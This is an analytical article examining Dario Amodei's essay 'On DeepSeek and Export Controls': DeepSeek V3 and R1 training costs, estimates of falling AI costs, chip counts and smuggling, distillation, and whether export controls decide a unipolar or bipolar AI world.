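# Dario Amodei's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls": falling AI costs, chip controls and the prospect of a unipolar or bipolar world

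## What was the essay answering, and what does it argue?

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* is an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US AI company Anthropic. He published it on his website on 29 January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then the leading model of its kind, in mathematics and coding. The essay defends US export controls, which restrict foreign sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Amodei disagrees with the many commentators who took DeepSeek's model, apparently built with few chips and little money, as proof that the controls had failed.

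Amodei wrote as an interested party. Anthropic sells models that compete with DeepSeek's, and a few weeks earlier he had called for tighter controls in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser. He also knew the technology well. Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a short blog post about the essay, recalled that Amodei had led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and had co-written the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which much of the essay's argument relies on.

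### DeepSeek's two releases

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer Capital Management, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng cofounded the fund in 2015 and started DeepSeek in 2023. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Washington think tank CSIS traces part of the company's success to this parentage, because fast trading rewards engineers who can get the most speed out of a data centre. The fund also financed DeepSeek. Kevin Xu, an investor interviewed for ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, compared the company to a university laboratory, with no pressure to earn money from its models.

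DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, on the day after Christmas 2024. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Xu pointed out that these were about the worst dates for getting Western press coverage, and the news took about a week to have its full effect. By 27 January DeepSeek's phone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On the same day shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%. Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap, biggest one-day loss*.

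In Washington the question was what this meant for the controls. A common inference was that chips mattered less than policymakers had assumed. American Action Forum's *Sustaining U.S. AI Leadership*, for instance, cites DeepSeek's release as evidence that progress in AI does not depend solely on access to the most powerful chips. Some went further and said the controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary published the same day as Amodei's essay, suggested that the rules "may actually be accelerating" China's progress, since engineers short of computing power learn to use it better. By early February some people wanted the controls lifted altogether, a view that RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reported and rejected. A day before Amodei's essay, Ball (2025) had likewise argued in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It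 Doesn't* that the breakthrough did not invalidate the controls.

### How DeepSeek built V3

Amodei regards V3 as the real innovation of the two, and he singles out two pieces of engineering.

The first is a "mixture of experts". In an ordinary "dense" language model, every parameter (one of the numbers that the model adjusts as it learns) helps process every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture of experts splits most of the model's layers into many small sub-networks, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A typical layer in V3 sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, plus one extra expert that processes every token. As a result, only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active for any one token, according to DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) put the training computation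 at about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. V3 still beat that model on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

The other is a compressed key-value cache. A model refers back to all the earlier text as it writes, so it stores two sets of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for each token it has processed. This store grows with the length of the text until memory becomes the bottleneck. DeepSeek trained V3 to compress the keys and values into one much shorter list and store only that, which takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 and 327 for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs 7 gigabytes and Llama 3.1 needs 52. The saving comes mostly when people use the model, so it helps explain DeepSeek's low prices more than its low training cost.

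DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit rather than the usual 16-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. It arranged the work so that chips could compute while data travelled between them. This mattered a great deal because DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips.

### Where the $6 million comes from

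The famous figure is a short multiplication. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes 2.664 million hours. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 hours, and the final tuning 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

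2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

On 2,048 chips this comes to about eight weeks. The $2 is an assumption, and at $3 the same run would have cost $8.4 million. More importantly, the figure is a final-run cost, which covers only the training run that produced the model. According to the technical report, it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (an ablation experiment removes one component to see how much it contributes). It also excludes salaries and the purchase of a chip cluster. DeepSeek never claimed that the figure included these expenses, and it was others who compared it with the billions that US companies spend in total. Amodei takes the $6 million at face value, but notes that outsiders can verify the size of the model and not the number of tokens.

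### What R1 added

R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek got there by reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on top of the pretrained V3. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, say a mathematics problem, and produces 16 attempts. A simple program scores each one for correctness and format. The training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the rest less likely, in proportion to

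advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and that the reward depends only on correctness. The mean reward is 0.25, and each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The rarer the right attempts are, the larger the advantage each one gets.

A first version, R1-Zero, had only this training, with no human-written solutions to imitate. Its score on the AIME, a US mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations, more conventional tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, and o1 scored 79.2%. The gains were much smaller where DeepSeek had done little of this training. On a test of real software repairs,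 R1 solved 49.2% of the problems and V3 solved 42.0%.

In a later version of their paper, Guo and colleagues say that making R1 from V3 took 147,000 chip-hours, which would cost $294,000 at the same assumed rent. That is about a twentieth of the figure for V3, and it supports Amodei's guess in January that R1 was "probably very cheap" to make once V3 existed.

Amodei slightly oversimplifies when he calls V3 a "pure pretrained model" and R1 the second stage. DeepSeek tuned the released V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1-type model, a technique called distillation. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, also questioned his low opinion of R1's originality. The commenter thought R1-Zero was the striking result, and asked whether the big laboratories had really known of it already or whether Amodei was playing it down.

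### The export rules up to January 2025

In late August 2022, the US government wrote to Nvidia and its rival AMD to limit their sales to China, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls* records. On 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, announced the first general rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making chips.

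The chip rule covered only chips that exceeded both of two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of the links to other chips, so a chip that stayed under either could still go to China. Officials told CSIS that they had expected Nvidia to take years to produce a new chip of this kind. But Nvidia blew tiny fuses on finished A100 chips, which slowed the links without reducing the processing power, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not fix it until October 2023.

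The Bureau of Industry and Security set out that fix in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The new rule dropped link speed as a test and covered any chip that exceeded either the old limit on processing power or a new one on "performance density", roughly processing power per unit of chip area. It also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, complied with the rule. It is weaker for training but good at running finished models.

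| Nvidia chip | Sale to China, October 2022 to October 2023 | Sale to China after the October 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | illegal without a licence | illegal without a licence |
| A800, H800 | legal | illegal without a licence |
| H20 | not yet on the market | legal as of January 2025 |

The US tightened its chip export controls twice more just before the essay appeared. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended them to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and to more chipmaking tools, as The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) summarises. Then the outgoing Biden administration introduced a three-tier scheme that gave 18 allies easy access to chips and limited most other countries' access.

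### Three dynamics

Amodei sets out three patterns in AI development before he turns to policy. The first, known as scaling laws, is that models improve smoothly and predictably as they are trained with more computing power. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

Next, the curve shifts as researchers find ways to get the same result from less computing power, by changing the model's design or using the hardware better. New hardware has the same effect. Amodei calls each improvement a compute multiplier. A 2x multiplier halves every price on the curve, so that 40% now costs $5 million and 60% costs $50 million. He says every leading company regularly finds small multipliers (about 1.2x), sometimes medium ones (2x) and once in a while a very large one (10x), and these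 gains compound. In 2020 his team estimated the gain from better algorithms alone at 1.68x a year. For early 2025, he guesses that the gain from all sources is about 4x a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million one year costs $25 million the next, and this falling cost of a given ability is the cost curve.

The third dynamic is a change in what companies scale. From 2020 to 2023 they scaled pretraining. In 2024 they also began scaling reinforcement learning for reasoning, and because every company was still spending little on it, raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei calls this early period a "crossover point", when several companies can make a good reasoning model if they start from a strong pretrained one. He expects it to end quickly as spending on this stage rises to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

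Amodei thinks a falling cost curve increases the demand for chips. In his example, a company with $100 million and a 2x efficiency multiplier can build a model that solves 60% of the tasks and keep $50 million. It can also spend the whole sum and, if the pattern holds between his round numbers, get a model that solves about 66%. Amodei argues that companies always take the second option and then look for more money, "limited only by the company's financial resources", because a more intelligent model is worth so much more than it costs. People who expect savings, he argues, picture AI as a product of fixed quality that gets cheaper. If he is right, investors had no reason to sell Nvidia on the news of an efficient model, and he called the fall in its shares "baffling".

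### The argument in outline

From these premises Amodei reasons as follows:

1. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls by about four times a year, and DeepSeek's models are roughly where that trend would put them. The novelty is that a Chinese company got there first.
2. Companies put such savings into stronger models, so spending on training will keep rising until AI is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things.
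3. Building AI of that kind will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.
4. Several US companies will have the chips. China's own chips will not compete with American designs any time soon, so China would have to get them from abroad.
5. Only well-enforced export controls can stop China from getting millions of chips. They are therefore the main influence on whether the world becomes unipolar, with the most powerful AI only in the US and allied countries, or bipolar, with China having it too.
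6. A bipolar world could let China take a commanding military lead, while a unipolar one might give democracies a lasting advantage. The US should therefore keep the controls, enforce them and extend them to chips such as the H20.

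## Did DeepSeek's models fit the expected fall in costs?

Amodei's case begins with a short calculation. He compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay. If costs fall by 4x a year, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have become cheaper by a factor of

4^(9/12) = 2.8 to 4^(12/12) = 4

which Amodei rounds to "3-4x". He also judges V3 to be about 2x worse than Sonnet on the scaling curve, so that half of Sonnet's computing power would have been enough to match it. Doubling the 4x gives 8x. DeepSeek could therefore have trained V3 for an eighth of Sonnet's cost without doing anything unusual, and he concludes that the company was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

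### Checking the sum

Amodei counts the 9 to 12 months up to the date of his essay, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. He himself puts the gap between the two models at 7 to 10 months. If costs fall 4x a year, they would fall 2.2x to 3.2x over that gap, or 4.5x to 6.3x after doubling, so his 8x is too high on his own premises.

The actual saving is harder to calculate, because Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". V3's final run cost $5.6 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4x cheaper, which is on the trend. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was 9x cheaper and DeepSeek beat the trend. Without the 2x discount for quality, DeepSeek beat the trend at either price. Amodei suspects that V3 fell short of the trend, but that would require Sonnet to have cost less than roughly $25 million to $35 million, and only Anthropic knows whether it did.

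Amodei's 2x discount is also a judgment, though he calls it "quite generous" to DeepSeek. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) offers a rough way to check it. The paper combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, on which doubling the training computation adds about 0.12 points. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 1.81, and the version released under the same name that October scores 1.97. That difference is equivalent to multiplying training computation by about 2.6, so the choice of Sonnet matters more than Amodei's discount, and he does not specify which one he means.

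He applies the same discount to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 1.77. But *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, says V3 beat GPT-4o. By benchmarks, then, the 2x discount looks too harsh against GPT-4o and more reasonable against the October Sonnet. Amodei would reply that benchmarks miss what Sonnet does best, such as real-world coding, and he admits that the scaling curve is "a crude average".

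### Where the 4x comes from

The starting point is a 2020 study of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. It counted the operations needed to train a classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in neural networks. By 2019 researchers needed 44 times fewer operations, which means efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown 2^(12/16) = 1.68x a year. The result depends somewhat on how long AlexNet was trained. If its makers had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, they would have lost almost no accuracy, and the measured gain would have been 30x.

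Amodei gives two reasons for estimating more than 1.68x a year. That figure leaves out better hardware and better use of it, and he thinks progress has sped up since. The first reason explains only part of the difference. Hernandez and Brown put the gain from hardware over the same seven years at 11x. Multiplying that by the 44x gain gives 484x, or about 2.4x a year. Amodei says he is guessing at the remaining increase to 4x.

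Later researchers have measured language models directly, though in computation rather than dollars. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study by the research institute Epoch AI, examined 231 models and found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, a 2.8x reduction each year. The uncertainty range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, and the study covers only pretraining.

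Ho and colleagues got a higher figure using their scale of ability. They first used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much a model gains from extra computation when nothing else changes. Then they looked at how much the best models improved each year beyond what their extra computation would explain. The result is about 6x a year, but it depends heavily on which Llama generation they use. Using Llama 2 gives 4x and using Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x.

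In 2026 a researcher at Epoch AI surveyed this literature in *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. His estimate includes the later stages of training, which the older estimates mostly miss. He doubts that better algorithms explain most of the gain. GPT-2 and V3 are almost six years apart, so 10x a year would imply a millionfold gain between two designs that are not very different. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data.

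Some of it also comes from scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 computing budgets) to one design change, the move from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which all of today's leading language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. In small experiments, it rose from 6.3x at 10^15 operations to 26x at 3 × 10^16. The big gains at the frontier are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, so they call for some caution. Still, if progress comes in rare jumps, a smooth yearly rate is a poor guide to what to expect in any particular 7 to 10 months.

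The estimate closest to DeepSeek's situation comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the computation needed for a given ability falls once some company has reached it. Followers have the advantage of knowing that the ability is achievable, and they can train on the leader's outputs. For 2023 to 2025, the paper puts the fall at 16x or 60x a year, depending on the averaging method. A critic in the comments objected that the detailed results included figures of about 1.2x and of more than 19,000x, and that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, but agreed that 3x is too low for catching up.

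The table applies each rate to the gap of 7 to 10 months. V3's actual saving was 5.4x if Sonnet cost $30 million and 9x if it cost $50 million.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Expected saving if V3 equals Sonnet | Expected saving if V3 is 2x worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, guess for early 2025 | 4x | 2.2x–3.2x | 4.5x–6.3x |
| Epoch AI, pretraining only | 2.8x | 1.8x–2.4x | 3.7x–4.8x |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6x | 2.8x–4.5x | 5.7x–8.9x |
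| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10x | 3.8x–6.8x | 7.7x–14x |
| MIRI, lower figure for catching up | 16x | 5.0x–10x | 10x–20x |

The newer estimates mostly support Amodei's claim. If costs fall 16x a year, V3 is on trend even with no discount for quality, and if they fall 10x, V3 with the discount may well be behind. This reasoning is partly circular, because DeepSeek's own models are among the efficient ones that set the recent pace. The range of estimates, 2x to 50x, is also so wide that hardly any result would have counted as a break with the trend. It is fair to say that V3 was not an outlier, but the more precise claim, that it was on trend "at best", depends on a number that Anthropic keeps private.

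Another check doesn't depend on Sonnet's cost. In *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, written in early 2025, Epoch AI compared V3 with the leading US models and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind in efficiency. It also found DeepSeek's reported cost entirely plausible, and "if anything high" for a model of this design.

### Why API prices measure something else

Amodei supports his trend by comparing the prices of GPT-4 and Sonnet. Sonnet came out 15 months later, beat GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks and had an API price (what developers pay to use a model) about 10x lower. He notes that V3's saving is smaller than that.

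But an API price is what a company charges to run a finished model, while training cost is what it spent to make the model. The two are connected, as Amodei says, since a more efficient design usually lowers both. Training cost can also rise while the price falls, because a company can spend more on training a small model to make it cheaper to run. Prices also depend on competition and profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these influences by looking only at open models, where competition keeps margins thin, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It attributed the remaining improvement, about 3x a year, to better algorithms.

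R1 shows how misleading prices can be as a guide to costs. It was priced at $2.20 per million output tokens when o1 was priced at $60, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributed the gap mostly to OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's willingness to sell at close to cost.

### Was R1 the lesser achievement?

Amodei finds R1 "much less interesting" than V3 as engineering, and guesses that it was cheap to add. DeepSeek published the cost in September 2025, in the version of its R1 paper that appeared in *Nature*. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a total of $294,000, of which $202,000 went on R1-Zero, $10,000 on creating training data and $82,000 on R1 itself. The total excludes preparatory experiments with a smaller model. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* shows how easily the old confusion about the $6 million could start again, since R1 was built on V3. Scientific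 American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* did point out that the $294,000 came on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model.

The disclosure went against some informed guesses. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek withheld R1's computing needs because they would reveal a larger stock of chips. DeepSeek says it used 512 H800s, which took about eight days to train R1-Zero and a little over three to train R1. Nobody outside the company has the records to confirm this, but Amodei seems to have been right about the cost.

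His ranking of the two models is more open to dispute. The commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* who preferred R1-Zero found it strange that the essay never mentions it, and quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test, who called it "significantly more important than R1". R1-Zero learned to write longer answers and go back over its own steps without human-written solutions to imitate. This suggested that human examples were less necessary than many had assumed, and it was news to everyone outside the big laboratories because OpenAI had not published its method for o1.

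V3 does matter more than R1 for cost, which was Amodei's subject. Reinforcement learning works much better on a strong base model, because a weak one rarely produces a right answer for the training to reward. But Amodei leaves out R1-Zero, which makes R1 look more like a plain copy of o1 than it was. The omission is odd, because R1-Zero is also the best evidence for his view that any company with a strong pretrained model could now build a reasoning model cheaply.

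### Did the crossover point end?

As Amodei said, several companies could make good reasoning models in January 2025, though he expected this to "rapidly cease". Google had released one a month before R1, and Patel and colleagues noted that it was cheaper to use than R1 and beat it on the three benchmarks for which Google gave results.

Amodei predicted that several companies would only temporarily be able to make good reasoning models. Taken literally, that prediction has not come true, and more companies make such models now than when he wrote. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in September 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and both companies have released stronger versions since. Google makes reasoning models of similar strength. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, also make good reasoning models, though theirs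 are some distance behind.

The cost of staying at the frontier has risen much as he expected. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Amodei's forecast has held up reasonably well if he meant that only a few rich companies would be able to make the very best reasoning models, but it was wrong if he meant that the others would no longer make good ones. He did not define "good", and the standard has risen a lot since R1.

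### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

V3's final training run used 2,048 chips, but Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek has 50,000 Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He argues from this that the company's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of US AI labs.

The figure is an estimate from SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues "believe" DeepSeek has access to around 50,000 Hoppers, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with orders for many more H20s. DeepSeek shares the chips with its parent, High-Flyer, which also uses them for trading. SemiAnalysis puts the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of the same report, gives $1.3 billion, so SemiAnalysis seems to have revised its number.

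Amodei had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. In a footnote he corrects this to a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, which he says "doesn't change the situation much". The correction matters more than he allows because, if SemiAnalysis is right, about 30,000 of the chips are H20s, which are weak for training, and some of those may still have been on order. Amodei guesses that the major US companies had 2 to 3 times as many chips as DeepSeek, which would be 100,000 to 150,000. Compared with DeepSeek's 20,000 H100s and H800s, that is a gap of 5 to 7.5 times in chips suited to training.

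Amodei's broader point about total spending is sound. Epoch AI looked at three AI companies, two of them Chinese, and found that final training runs used only a minority of each company's research computing. Most of the money goes on experiments. SemiAnalysis also puts the cost of DeepSeek's chips at $500 million or more. Even the minimum is of the same order as Anthropic's computing bill for 2023, although DeepSeek built up its hardware over several years and Anthropic's bill covers only one.

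### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

Amodei rejects the idea that DeepSeek became efficient because it lacked chips, which would suggest that the export controls helped a competitor improve. He says the company was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than its US rivals and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations.

The evidence is against Amodei on one point. DeepSeek's own papers on V3 describe design choices made for the H800, a chip with slower links to other chips because of the export rules. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the experts that process a token are on other chips, so the data has to be sent to them. Epoch AI calculated that sending it once per layer over the slower network between servers would have taken about 11 days of a 55-day run. With the return trips and the second pass that training requires, communication alone could have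 taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek overlapped computation with data transfer, and it also arranged for nearby experts to process the same tokens, which kept more of the traffic on the faster links inside each server. The chips still ran at only about 23% of their theoretical speed, and Epoch AI thought the real puzzle was why V3 had cost so much.

Scarcity explains the other innovations less well. The H800 has the same computing power as the H100, so the controls gave DeepSeek no special reason to save memory by compressing the key-value cache. They didn't favour a mixture of experts either, because that design strains slow links more than a dense model does. Patel and colleagues report that leading US laboratories, which faced no export controls, had been training in 8-bit arithmetic for some time. They also mention job advertisements in which DeepSeek boasted of access to tens of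 thousands of chips without limits on use, which suggests that it wasn't rationing its experiments.

A general shortage of chips could still have encouraged DeepSeek to look for more efficient designs. Epoch AI accepts that companies with little computing power have more reason to try risky designs that save it, since a failure wastes less than it would at a company with far larger training runs. But it notes that transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of computing power. Testing a new idea takes a lot of it, so a company short of chips can test fewer ideas. Amodei is probably right that the controls were not the main cause, though his best evidence, the 50,000 chips, is weaker than he suggests.

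## Do chips decide whether one country or two will have the most powerful AI?

If efficiency gains only raise the demand for chips, a country that can't get enough chips will fall behind, however good its engineers are. This is how Amodei gets from the cost curve to his forecast of a unipolar or bipolar world. He expects powerful AI to take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He doesn't show how he arrived at these two figures, but they are consistent with each other. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, which cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, a million chips would cost $20 billion.

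Amodei thinks China would need foreign chips because he doesn't expect Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, to match Nvidia in quality or perhaps in quantity. In his earlier op-ed with Pottinger, he noted that no significant cluster of Huawei's AI chips existed outside China, which suggested to him that the company was struggling to supply its own country.

Amodei's predictions rest on two further premises. One is that a US lead could last because AI can help build better AI, though he calls this only a possibility. The other is that China could gain more power than the US from equally good models, because it could put more talent, money and attention into military uses and already has a large industrial base. In a footnote, he says he wants to deny China military dominance, not the medical or scientific benefits of AI.

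### Could China get a million chips anyway?

Amodei writes that the controls are working even though DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its US rivals. He says they were only ever meant to keep millions of chips out of China, not a few tens of thousands.

Amodei takes DeepSeek's reported mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since a company that could buy freely would have bought only H100s. But SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40,000 of DeepSeek's 50,000 chips were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia designed to be legal in China. That suggests smuggling was modest and the rules had large gaps. His answer also made the central claim almost impossible to test in January 2025, because the real test would come only when a Chinese company tried to assemble a million chips.

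Amodei argues that smuggling on that scale would be too visible. Traders can hide $1 billion of business but hardly $10 billion, and a million chips are physically hard to move. According to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), US prosecutors have since accused three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. SemiAnalysis valued DeepSeek's servers, which held 50,000 chips, at about $1.6 billion. At that price, $2.5 billion buys around 80,000 chips, or fewer if the chips were newer and more expensive. This one alleged scheme may therefore have moved more chips than DeepSeek had, but less than a tenth of the million that Amodei considers hard to move. Prosecutors found it, as he would expect, but it is not known how many others they missed, if any.

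Offshore data centres are a bigger problem for his argument. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted US chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This is legal because US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, so stricter enforcement of the same rules wouldn't stop it. The 2025 essay doesn't mention this route. Closing it would take new rules, which Anthropic now asks for.

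### How far behind are Chinese companies?

Chinese companies have stayed close to their US rivals with far fewer chips. Anthropic's May paper put US models "at least several months" ahead. In October, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, described the US lead in research as a few months. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said China could lag by up to nine months. The state-owned newspaper's report *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure is hard to compare with the others, because scores also converge when a test becomes too easy for all the models.

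The gap in computing power is much wider. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. A study cited by Anthropic gives a ratio of 11 to 1 if the US tightens its controls.

The cost curve helps to explain how a ninefold gap in computing power can go with a lag of only months. Suppose that a Chinese company has *k* times less computing power than a US one, and that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year. The Chinese company can afford to match today's US model once the cost has fallen *k* times, which takes

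lag in years = log *k* / log *r*

| Yearly fall in cost | Lag with 3.5x less computing power | Lag with 9x less |
|---|---|---|
| 4x (Amodei's guess for early 2025) | 11 months | 19 months |
| 16x (MIRI's lower figure for catching up) | 5 months | 10 months |
| 60x (MIRI's higher figure for catching up) | 4 months | 6 months |

This rough calculation assumes that the Chinese company's computing power stays the same, and any growth would shorten the wait. Still, the reported lags fit the faster rates better than Amodei's 4x. A lead in chips delays the follower much less when the follower can learn from the leader.

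Anthropic argues that the chip shortage still holds Chinese companies back. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted US chips "huge, really huge", and says that the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media. Executives who want to buy chips have reason to stress the shortage, and officials have reason to deny it.

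### How much does distillation explain?

In January 2025 Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of Western models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's May paper gives distillation as one of the two main reasons Chinese companies keep up, along with their use of smuggled and offshore chips. It describes companies opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of US models, and quotes a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that spares companies from building their own data pipelines.

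Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation takes off China's lag. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown and US-derived. The US-derived group includes capabilities gained through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of US models as research assistants. They single out distillation because its influence is "plausibly significant" and it looks relatively fixable. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, calls distillation a commercial concern that Amodei presents as a security threat. Anthropic does have a commercial interest here, but distillation could still affect the military balance if it shortens China's lag.

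Distillation also complicates the claim that chips are "the most important determinant". Anthropic wants the US to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the follower's costs fall 4x a year, a lead that long requires a 4x to 16x advantage in computing power, which the US roughly has. If they fall 16x a year, it requires a 16x to 256x advantage, which no likely export rule would deliver. So Anthropic's target seems to depend on slowing how fast Chinese companies catch up. A ban on distillation would do only part of that, because published research and the knowledge that something can be done would still spread. Anthropic replies that chip controls and a ban on distillation support each other, because distillation itself needs a good deal of computing power.

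### Does "unipolar" mean that China never gets there?

Amodei describes a unipolar world as one where "only the US and its allies have these models", but he adds "at least temporarily". By this definition, a unipolar world might last only six months if China reaches powerful AI six months after the US.

Much therefore depends on whether the leader can use those months to pull away. Parrack thinks a 3.5x advantage in computing power might make research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of the advantage. At that rate a US company would gain nearly 11 months on its Chinese rival every year. So far the lag has not grown that way. In January 2025 Amodei estimated that V3 was 7 to 10 months behind US models, and the recent estimates are no longer than that. Chinese companies may make up most of the lost ground by copying, or AI may have only just begun to do enough of the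 research for the effect to appear. Parrack expects extra computing power to speed up research more as AI improves.

By May 2026 Anthropic was describing a favourable scenario in which US companies release models with large new abilities in 2028 and China gets similar ones in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Treating the lead as a delay is more realistic than the 2025 essay's two "starkly different worlds", but it makes it harder to say how much a given lead matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it lasts and whether it is large enough to defeat the other side's defences. He writes that a system that could break into American weapons undetected would matter a great deal, while a higher place on a leaderboard might not.

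### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised the 2025 essay and returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He first objects that the predicted dates keep slipping. The essay predicted powerful AI for 2026 or 2027, the new paper is about 2028, and Ding says he has heard since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away.

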